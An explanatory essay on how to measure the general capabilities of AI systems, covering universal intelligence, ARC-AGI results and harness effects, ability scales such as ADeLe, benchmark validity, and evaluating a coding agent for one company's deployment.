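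Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find weights for the machines. He imagined moving at random from one machine to another, with moves more likely when the translator is short, and looked for stable long-run probabilities to use as the weights. No such probabilities exist. Another proposal is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. This requirement may also fail to exclude the rigged machines. For one kind of rigged machine, Leike and Hutter calculated that the translator in one direction needs only about 10 bits when the allowed margin is 0.001. In the other direction, the length grows with the complexity of the favoured behaviour, so the translator can be short when that behaviour is as simple as "do nothing".

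The choice of machine does much less harm in pure prediction. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, a predictor based on the same weights makes a limited number of errors on any computable sequence, and a different machine changes that limit only by a constant. A predictor sees the right answer after each guess, so it can recover from bad initial assumptions. An agent that never tries an action doesn't find out what reward the action would have brought, so AIXI can keep a bad assumption forever. Leike and Hutter point out that extra exploration can reduce this problem. That would improve the agent, but the evaluator would still have to choose a machine to score it.

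Practical versions of the measure have the same difficulty. Legg and Hutter suggested generating environment programs at random, running the agent in each one and weighting its score by the program's length. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to turn the definition into a usable test. The length of an actual program can replace K(μ), which can't be computed. But the programs still have to be written in some language, and a game that is short in one language may be long in another. An evaluator could repeat the test in several languages and report whether the ranking changes. This would show how much the choice of language matters for the agents and languages tested, but not for all possible ones.

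### Choosing the weights openly

If someone has to choose the weights, they can do it with a purpose in mind. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had earlier defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", took this approach in 2010 with a measure called pragmatic general intelligence. In simplified form it is

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g), summed over environments μ and goals g.

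Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment, and V is how well the agent achieves the goal there. Universal intelligence is roughly the special case in which ν(μ) is 2^(−K(μ)) and each environment has its own goal.

Suppose the repair agent from the earlier example succeeds on 60% of bug fixes and 20% of requests for new features. For a customer whose requests are 70% bug fixes and 30% new features, it scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. For a customer with the opposite mix, it scores 0.32. Both scores are correct, and anyone with a different mix can substitute their own weights, but each score is indexed to a particular mix of requests. If an evaluator puts all the weight on one deployment, Π is the agent's performance in that deployment.

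François Chollet, the creator of the ARC tests, objected to adding up performance for a different reason. A system can be good at a task because its designers built in the answer or because it has practised a great deal, and neither requires much intelligence. In 2019 he defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks within a stated scope. If two systems with the same prior knowledge reach the same level at an unfamiliar game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10,000, the first is more intelligent with respect to games of that kind.

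Legg and Hutter's measure also favours fast learners, because a slow learner misses rewards along the way. But they didn't want to count the computing power an agent uses. They argued that a rat with human-level abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

### ARC, a test of learning new tasks

Chollet published his definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the latest version, the puzzles require only basic notions such as objects and simple geometry. This is meant to put people and machines on an equal footing. A person takes about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle in the first version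 and about 300 seconds in ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025.

ARC-AGI-3, the current version, appeared in March 2026 and replaced the grids with small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the test's organisers, equates this measure with learning efficiency. The score doesn't count anything the system learned in training, so it captures only part of Chollet's definition.

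AI systems have caught up quickly. The winner of the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% this year. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) found that on 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person tested.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend heavily on the harness. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. With a "provider adapter", the harness keeps the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways, and Faisal gives the December results for two newer models.

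| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points in the standard harness and by 2.5 with the adapters. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score in the standard harness, at 81.2%. The harness also changes the effect of other settings. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to the maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7% in the standard harness, but only from 98.4% to 98.6% with the adapter.

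OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness understated its models. The two settings were retained reasoning and compression of the history. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the settings on. The adapter score is the better guide for a customer who turns these settings on.

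An evaluator couldn't use Legg and Hutter's formula to determine which figure is the real score of GPT-6 Astra. The formula scores agents, and the same model in two harnesses can choose different actions after the same history, so it counts as two agents. The evaluator would still have to choose a harness, even with a perfect sum over all environments. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 with an open model, no internet access and a single graphics processor. He credits a combination of design, training and other choices, not any one component, so it is hard to say how much of the score is due to the model.

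ARC's scope is also open to dispute. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but the test covers only a small part of that range. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle, and notes that the test's creators largely control which tasks go into it. Faisal reports a result from this year that supports the warning. A model with 76 million parameters (learned weights), tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. It is hard to believe that this model has a third of the general intelligence of one that scores 100%. *PotARCin* (2026) raises a related doubt about ARC-AGI-1, which is that a system that produces the right grid may not have learned the rule well enough to use it in closely related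 puzzles.

The scope also changes over time. The organisers design each version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so they pick tasks that existing systems can't do. Faisal reports that they plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Choosing tasks this way is a sensible way to find out what AI still lacks, which is the organisers' stated aim, but it makes the weights depend partly on the weaknesses of existing models. A score therefore describes a model relative to a particular year's selection of tasks.

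### A capability over a chosen task family

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, define a capability as a summary of how a model responds to all the tasks in a chosen family. The summary could be the average error rate in each of several environments or the worst error rate in any of them. Changing the family changes the capability. They then ask when an evaluator who sees only the model's answers can work out the summary from a finite number of queries.

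For an average over one known distribution of tasks, random sampling is enough, whatever the model is like inside. With m environments that have nothing in common, the evaluator can do little better than test each one separately, and needs a number of samples proportional to m/ε², where ε is the error allowed. If the environments overlap, a shared sample can do much of the work. The number needed is then at most proportional to

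(1 + D) × log(m/δ) / ε²,

where δ is the accepted risk of missing the target accuracy and D measures how badly one shared sample fits the environments. To find D, take a distribution q from which to draw the shared sample, and for each environment p work out the average under q of (p/q − 1)². D is the largest of these values when q is the choice that makes the largest as small as possible.

Suppose 60% of the bugs from one group of customers are in Python and 40% in JavaScript, while another group has the opposite mix. The evaluator tests equal numbers of both. To estimate the result for the first group, the evaluator counts each Python bug 1.2 times and each JavaScript bug 0.8 times, then swaps the weights for the second group. D is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.04, so one sample can serve both groups with few extra bugs. If the groups had no kinds of bug in common, D would be 1 and the factor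 (1 + D) would be 2, so the evaluator would need as many bugs as for two separate tests. The method requires the evaluator to know the mix in each group, and Wu and colleagues leave the case of a partly unknown family for later work.

Claims that a model always follows a rule are much harder to establish. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a model can add any two whole numbers from 0 to 65,535. There are about 4.3 billion such sums. One model gets them all right, and another gets a randomly placed block of 1,073 wrong. A million tests have at most a 25% chance of hitting the block. If they miss it, the two models look identical. An evaluator who is equally likely to face either model will therefore judge wrongly at least three times in eight. Wu and colleagues proved a general version of this result for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, and expect something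 similar for neural networks.

The same million tests would be ample for a claim about the model's average accuracy. If the evaluator picks the sums at random and the model gets them all right, its error rate is almost certainly below about three in a million. That may be good enough for a calculator used by ordinary customers, but it is much less reassuring if someone may have hidden a fault on purpose and knows which inputs trigger it.

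Wu and colleagues' result doesn't rule out certification when the evaluator knows something about how the model works. For example, a parity function outputs whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. If an evaluator knows that a model computes some parity function, and it's the wrong one, the model will give wrong answers on exactly half of all inputs, so twenty random tests would miss the error only about once in a million times. An evaluator who tests a language model only through its answers has no such guarantee about how its errors are spread.

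### Whether the dependence on environments disappears

All of these measures still depend on environments. In Legg and Hutter's, the dependence is in the reference machine, where it is easy to overlook. The later measures require the evaluator to name weights or a set of tasks, which is better because other people can then disagree with the choice and recalculate the result.

An evaluator can also check how much the choice of weights matters. In the example with two environments, the evaluator can report that agent 1 wins whenever A has more than 1.6 times the weight of B. Sometimes the weights won't matter, because one model does at least as well as another on every task in the family. Leike and Hutter's proof rules this out for the family of all computable environments, but not for a limited family, such as the bugs that a company's customers send. Whether real models differ this consistently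 has to be measured. Researchers who fit ability scales to test data start from the scores instead of fixing the weights in advance.

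## Estimating general abilities that predict new tasks

Evaluators need an ability scale because developers release models without knowing most of the jobs people will give them. If a model had only one job, an evaluator could sample that job and report the success rate. Burden (2024) adds in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that people can combine tasks however they like, for example by asking for the solution to an equation as a Latin poem. The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can differ. Ten features with five possible values each give nearly 10 million combinations.

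Separate tests of each deployment also come too late for some decisions. A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, so it has to consider future uses beforehand. A government that needs a year to prepare power companies for a new kind of cyberattack wants a warning before anyone has built the tool for it. In both cases, the worrying use has no setting yet, so evaluators can't tie a result to one. A measure of general ability could help if it predicts how the model will do on tasks nobody has tried.

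Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a related argument in *Levels of AGI* (2023), which ranks systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. One of their principles is to judge a system by its potential, so it qualifies if it can do the required tasks, even if nobody has deployed it. Requiring deployment would bring in legal and social obstacles that have little to do with what the system can do, and deploying a system to test it could be unsafe. Evaluators must still choose the tasks and the harness.

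### General AI as a profile of abilities

More recent proposals describe general AI by a profile of mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of its abilities. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human mental abilities, and gives each a weight of 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

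*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the scores lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. If an evaluator instead multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, GPT-5 would get zero overall, because at least one of its scores is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would be badly impaired, and recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

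They also warn against "capability contortions", such as giving a model a search tool to make up for unreliable recall. An evaluator who takes the tool away learns more about the model's memory but less about what users will get. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out a similar gap in the definition, which doesn't specify whether success counts if someone has to prompt the system.

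In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) drew up their own list of ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. They would give private tests of each faculty to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The system's profile would show what percentage of those adults it outperforms on each faculty. They illustrate this with hypothetical systems. They also found large gaps in existing tests of metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), attention, learning and social cognition.

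### Item response theory

A profile of this kind needs a method for turning answers into ability scores. One candidate is item response theory, which comes from educational and psychological testing and puts test takers and questions on the same scale. In a common version,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger test takers from weaker ones. With a = 1, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1, and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. With a = 2, the chances at difficulties 0 and 2 become 88% and 12%. Another version allows for guessing. With four answers to choose from, the 27% becomes about 45%, because a model that doesn't know the answer still has a one in four chance of picking it.

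The evaluator doesn't know the abilities or difficulties in advance, so the method estimates both by finding the values that best fit a table of which models answered which questions correctly. A model that gets questions right when most others fail will receive a high θ. The evaluator can then put models that took different tests on one scale if the tests have enough models or questions in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks in this way.

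This is convenient for comparing models but not enough for predicting performance on new tasks. A question has no difficulty value until some test takers have answered it. The ADeLe Team, which built a different kind of scale, also objects that this one shifts whenever evaluators add models or benchmarks. This is less of a problem with people, whose abilities change slowly from one generation to the next.

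Factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities behind many test scores, has the same weakness. The ADeLe Team cites three studies of language models, which found three, one and two factors. The studies used different models and benchmarks, and the study that found two relied mostly on mathematics and reasoning tests. A factor can also disappear because models improve. If every model in the sample can follow instructions, that ability explains none of the differences between their scores, so the analysis won't find it even if the tasks depend heavily on it.

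### Measuring the tasks as well as the model

A simpler problem with average scores is that they depend on the mix of easy and hard trials. Burnell, Burden and colleagues, in *Not a Number* (2022), imagine an agent that reaches a reward in 50 of 100 navigation trials. The evaluator then adds 1,000 trials with the reward directly in front of the agent. If the agent succeeds in all of them, its average rises from 50% to 95%, although its ability to navigate hasn't improved.

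To solve this, they record what makes each trial hard. They sort the trials into groups, such as small rewards far away or large rewards nearby, find the success rate in each group and average those rates with equal weight. The 1,000 extra trials all go into one easy group, so they barely affect the result if the agent was already succeeding there.

Burnell and colleagues applied this to 68 agents on 99 tasks from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition set in a simulated arena. Two of the agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close, while Sparklemotion's successes showed little pattern. A user might reasonably prefer Juohmaru because they can better tell when to rely on it.

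Giving every group the same weight is still a choice of weights. An evaluator who divided the long distances into more groups would lower the score of any agent that struggles with distance. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting the difficulty at which the agent's success rate falls to 50%. Item response theory also defines ability this way, but it estimates difficulty from other agents' results. Here the difficulty comes from a description of the task, so an evaluator can work it out even for a task nobody has attempted.

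### ADeLe

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, extended this idea to language models with a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). They wrote 18 scales for what a question can demand of whoever answers it. Eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

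Each scale runs from 0 to 5+, with three example questions at every level. On most of the knowledge scales, level 1 is primary-school material and level 5 is graduate study. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, and is 75% for a question with four options.

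The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced nearly 290,000 ratings on the 18 scales. Five people rated a sample of the questions and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

They then gave the questions to 15 language models and built an ability profile for each model, one scale at a time:

1. For each level of the scale, keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher rating. The chosen demand is then likely to be a main source of difficulty.
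2. Work out the model's success rate at each level.
3. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to these rates.
4. Take the level at which the curve crosses 50% as the model's ability.

For example, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences and an average score of 62% on the questions used to estimate it. If an evaluator repeated the level 5 questions 500 times, the average would fall below 40% but the ability would still be 4.3. Adding other models to the study wouldn't change the ability, because the curve uses only this model's answers.

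A profile can also suggest why a model will fail. In an example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the task demands 4. A planner could use the same comparison to see which ability would have to improve before the model could do a worrying task.

### How well the ratings predict success

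Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each language model. Each predictor uses a question's 19 ratings to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly. They compared this approach with two predictors that use the question's wording instead. One was a small Llama model given extra training to make these predictions, and the other used word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words.

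The table shows each method's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| What the predictor had to forecast | Demand ratings | Trained Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
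| Tasks left out of its training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of its training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings predicted success no better than the trained Llama on familiar tasks, but their predictions worsened less on unfamiliar ones. Their forecasts were also well calibrated. On benchmarks left out of training, predicted and actual success rates differed by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained Llama.

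These results are good evidence that demand ratings carry over to new text questions. The last row is the most relevant to uses that nobody has listed, but its average hides a difference between kinds of model. GPT-4o's AUROC fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For o1, which reasons at length before answering, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues think the main cause is a shortage of very hard questions and of varied combinations of demands. That is plausible but needs testing with a better set of questions. For now, o1's result is probably the better guide to current models, which also reason before answering.

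Microsoft's blog post *ADeLe* gives the method's accuracy on new tasks as about 88%. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which comes from new questions in familiar tasks and is not the percentage of correct forecasts.

It is also unclear how much of the predictive power comes from abilities. The predictors learn directly from the ratings and the model's past answers, without using the ability profile. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) report that a predictor still did fairly well with only three ratings: how unusual the question is, how long it takes and how hard it is to guess. Guessing depends on the format of the test, so some of the predictive power comes from how benchmark authors write questions.

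### How much the profile depends on the setting

ADeLe avoids the problem of a changing population of models, but its ratings still depend on how the task is given. The questions are text, and the models answered them without external tools. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search and not its memory. A model with a browser may need only a sensible search query to answer a question that would otherwise require graduate-level knowledge.

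A change of harness can have a similar effect, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The games were the same in both harnesses, so if only the games were rated, an evaluator would need a separate ability profile for each harness to explain both scores. Alternatively, the ratings could take the harness into account. A harness that retains the model's reasoning would then lower the demand on the model's memory, and the ability profile could stay the same across harnesses. That would be closer to a context-free measure, but it would require new ratings for every set of tools, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether such ratings predict well.

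Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two very similar wordings of a question will normally get the same ratings even if a model answers them differently. Such differences are less common with recent models but still occur.

The data also include very little interaction. Only about 300 questions contributed to the models' scores for understanding other minds, and answering a question about what someone believes is different from having a conversation with them. The questions don't include live systems that change as the model acts, so the profile of the software-repair agent's model wouldn't show whether it detects that its patch has broken a running service.

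Even without tools or interaction, the profiles can count a failure against the wrong ability. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives the example of a question rated 4 for formal sciences (such as mathematics) and 3 for natural sciences. A model with an ability of 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences will probably get it wrong for lack of scientific knowledge. But the method counts this as a failure in formal sciences and leaves the question out when estimating the model's ability in natural sciences. This problem is worse for models with more uneven abilities.

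The same analysis covers 21 models and finds that at least one has passed level 5 in every group of scales. No question in the set is rated above 5, so ability estimates above that level are extrapolations. They depend partly on the researchers' choice to pull the fitted curve towards zero success at an imaginary level 20. Evaluators should therefore be cautious about the difference between an ability of 6 and one of 7, and would need harder questions to measure it properly.

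The meaning of the levels is also uncertain. Zhou and colleagues base them on how many people you would have to ask to be 95% sure that at least one would answer correctly: 10 at level 1, 100 at level 2 and so on. Taken literally, this means that only about 3 people in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question, which is hard to reconcile with knowledge scales that put secondary-school material at that level. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that the reference population isn't calibrated within or across the scales, so a 4 for reasoning and a 4 for social knowledge may not be equally rare. It tries to fix this by estimating what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly. The Policy Lab's analysis considers that extrapolation too fragile to use for now.

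### Replies to these objections

Some of these limits apply to the first version of ADeLe, not to the general approach. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of scales for questions now rated 5+, which would extend the levels to 10 without changing the existing ones. The ADeLe Team also wants to cover systems that handle images or control robots. Live interaction may be harder to add, because a task's demands can depend on what the model has just done.

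Another objection is that the researchers chose the 18 scales themselves, and other people could have chosen different ones. The ADeLe Team replies that the initial choice matters little if evaluators then check which scales predict success and keep the useful ones. This is a good defence of ADeLe as a forecasting method but a weaker one of the 18 scores as a description of what a model is like, because if several sets of scales predict equally well, evaluators can't tell from the predictions which set is right.

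Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind largely accept the objection about the harness. They think separating a model from the tools and instructions around it will become impractical, and less informative because nobody will use the model without them. They would test the whole system and give people the same tools when collecting human scores for comparison. They admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Their profile would describe a model in a harness, so it would not be a context-free measure of the model, but it could still apply to many tasks. They also think it is essential to test a system directly on important tasks before a specific deployment.

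### How to tell that a scale has failed

Evaluators can test an ability scale by choosing a kind of task that wasn't used to build it, writing down the predicted success rates and then running the tasks. Suppose the ratings and past results give the repair agent an 80% chance of fixing each of 100 new bugs. If the forecasts were right and the outcomes independent, the agent would fix between about 72 and 88 bugs in 95% of such tests. If it fixed only 60, that would show that the forecast left out something about these bugs or about how the agent works on them.

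The evaluator should check whether the forecasts rank tasks correctly and whether they are too high or too low overall. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it can be high even if every forecast is 20 points too optimistic. A predictor can also get the average success rate right without identifying which tasks will fail. That may be enough for planning a budget, but it doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

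In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, word embeddings predicted GPT-4o's performance with an AUROC of 0.85 on familiar tasks but 0.40 on new benchmarks, worse than guessing. An evaluator who had tested them only on familiar tasks would have had no warning of this drop. For the same reason, ADeLe's success on new text benchmarks is only weak evidence about how well it would work for agents that spend hours using tools.

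A scale can also fail in ways that an overall accuracy figure doesn't reveal. If a model does no worse as the rated demand rises, the ratings don't describe what is difficult for that model. Sometimes a model's results depend on a feature that has nothing to do with the difficulty of the task. In the Animal-AI tests, Sparklemotion was fairly good at reaching rewards on its left but not on its right. An evaluator should compare the full set of ratings with a simpler predictor. If three ratings of length, familiarity and ease of guessing predict results on a new kind of task equally well, the scales for mental abilities add nothing to the forecast.

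A failed prediction doesn't by itself show what went wrong. Burden gives the example of a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test because it can't read. A language model may fail because it lacks the ability, because the ratings are wrong or because the harness cuts off its answer. With enough scales, an evaluator can fit almost any set of past results, so any scale added after a failure needs to be tested on tasks other than the ones that prompted it. A company with a single product and a steady supply of real requests may find it cheaper to test models directly on those requests.

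## Designing an evaluation for one deployment setting

A company that tests a model on its own requests gets a result tied to its own setting. Some researchers argue that benchmarks never give anything more general, whatever their names suggest. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues compared general benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. Grover walks through its rooms, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. The researchers argued that tests of "language understanding" have the same problem, because any benchmark is "inherently specific, finite and contextual". They objected to presenting the scores as measures of general ability, but not to using benchmarks.

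Their argument shows that a finite test can't cover a general ability. The test's score might still predict performance elsewhere, but only experiments can show whether it does. ADeLe's forecasts, for instance, did better than chance on benchmarks left out of their training.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of language model benchmarks, the degree to which a score is evidence about what the test claims to measure. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 2,189. GPT-4o mini cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445. The reviewers then recorded how each article defined what it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

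| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

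Drawing tasks from convenient sources can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Such an exam uses small numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers.

The percentages are rough because reviewers had to make judgement calls. When two of them coded the same articles, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark can also be valid even if its authors never argue that it is.

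Another way to check is to compare the scores. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't. One social bias benchmark ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks.

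A benchmark's label is therefore a poor guide to what it measures. The result also gives some support to general measures, because if differently named tests rank models alike, a single score may be enough to tell a strong model from a weak one. But the open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and models that far apart are much easier to rank than the three or four recent ones a company is likely to be choosing between.

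### Starting from a decision

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a way to decide what to measure before choosing a test. The evaluator collects concerns from the people who will use the system, answer for it or be affected by it. The evaluator then turns these concerns into observable properties or outcomes, works out whether a test on a computer would provide the evidence or someone has to watch the system in use, and writes all this up in a "Context Brief".

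Holmes and colleagues use the example of a hypothetical rail operator that wants software to rank job applicants. Staff ask whether the tool will save time or create rework, which becomes a question about productivity. Recruiters in a hurry may also accept the top-ranked applicants by default, and a test of the rankings alone wouldn't reveal this. Holmes and colleagues say that the method still needs to be tried in real deployments. It also relies on internal records that are often incomplete or out of date.

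*Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (Harvey, Moss and colleagues, 2026) recommends observing or interviewing the people who use a system in a particular application. It cites a study that found judges rarely used a tool for predicting reoffending. Testing the tool's accuracy would therefore have revealed little about what happened in those courts.

Suppose Tarnbrook, an invented company that makes appointment software for clinics, is thinking of buying the software-repair agent from the earlier example. It has to decide whether the agent should draft a patch for every new bug, with an engineer reviewing each draft.

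An engineer at Tarnbrook takes 240 minutes to fix a typical bug and r minutes to review a draft. If the engineer rejects the draft, it is no help and the work starts from scratch. When engineers accept a share p of the drafts, the average time per bug is

r + 240 × (1 − p) minutes.

The agent therefore saves time only if p is greater than r/240, and Tarnbrook can't get either p or r from a public benchmark score. If a review takes 40 minutes, engineers need to accept more than 17% of the drafts. If it takes 90 minutes, perhaps because the code is unfamiliar, they need to accept more than 37.5%. At an acceptance rate of 45%, the agent would save 68 minutes per bug in the first case and only 18 in the second.

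Tarnbrook's Context Brief would list the people affected, including the support staff who write up bugs and the clinics that use the software. It would record the rules, such as keeping the agent away from patients' records, and the ways the plan could go wrong. For example, engineers who are short of time might approve any patch that passes the tests. Tarnbrook would have to watch real reviews to find out how often this happens.

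### Defining success and choosing the bugs

Passing tests is a poor definition of success if people have to maintain the code afterwards. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, couldn't revise their work after feedback. METR therefore doesn't treat the rejections as evidence of a fundamental limit on what the agents can do.

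A company can turn some of its reviewers' demands into tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) does this for 303 repair tasks from 75 projects. One set of tests checks whether a patch works, and another checks whether it meets the extra requirements that maintainers set in code review. Tarnbrook might count a patch as a success if it passes both sets of tests, an engineer merges it, and nobody has to undo it within 30 days.

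The bugs should come from Tarnbrook's own records, because a company's bugs can differ a lot from those in public benchmarks. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025) describes a test of a deliberately simple agent on bugs from Google's internal tracker. Google's fixes were larger and more spread out than those in a popular open-source benchmark, and the bug reports mentioned fewer names from the code. With 20 attempts per bug, the agent produced at least one plausible patch for 73% of machine-reported bugs but only 25.6% of human-reported ones. When the researchers inspected the patches, they found a valid one for 43% and 17.9%, respectively.

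The agent is old and the researchers meant it to set a lower bound on performance, so these figures are weak evidence about current agents. The gap between the two kinds of bug is more useful. A company that tested only on machine-reported bugs would have overestimated the agent's success on human-reported ones by a factor of more than two.

Tarnbrook should therefore draw bugs at random from each kind and report the results separately. If engineers pick the bugs themselves, they may choose ones that seem suitable for an agent. Suppose Tarnbrook draws 200 human-reported bugs from the past six months. It restores the code to its state before each fix and removes the later history, so the agent can't find the answer there. If engineers would merge 90 of the 200 patches, the acceptance rate is 45%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 38% to 52%. With 90-minute reviews, even the bottom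 of that range is just above the break-even point.

The choice of reviewers can also affect the results. Volunteers who like the agent may accept more of its patches, and senior engineers may review them faster. Tarnbrook should use the people who would review patches after the purchase, in roughly the same proportions.

### Fixing the tools and running a live trial

Tarnbrook then specifies the model and harness versions, the token budget, the agent's web access and which parts of the code the agent may change. These settings should match the planned deployment, including any restrictions that make the agent's job harder.

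The evaluation should also record cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the harness moved a model's success rate by 0 to 8 percentage points but changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40. Two harnesses with the same success rate could therefore cost very different amounts to run.

A test on past bugs leaves out much of what people do at work, so the last step is a live trial. For eight weeks, Tarnbrook could assign new bugs at random to the agent or to the usual process, then compare the engineers' total time under each, including time lost on rejected drafts and on patches that someone later had to undo. Without random assignment, engineers would probably give the agent the easier bugs. The result would apply to Tarnbrook's bugs, staff and version of the agent, and using it for another company would require further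 assumptions.

### How the model and the setting interact

Tarnbrook could compare models in any convenient setting if a better setting helped them all equally.

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) tested models of three strengths on healthcare and finance tasks, using two versions of the surrounding context. The basic version had weak instructions, poorly specified tools and few guardrails. The engineered version improved all of these and gave the agent better information. The table shows the share of turns in which the agent made an error or did something unsafe.

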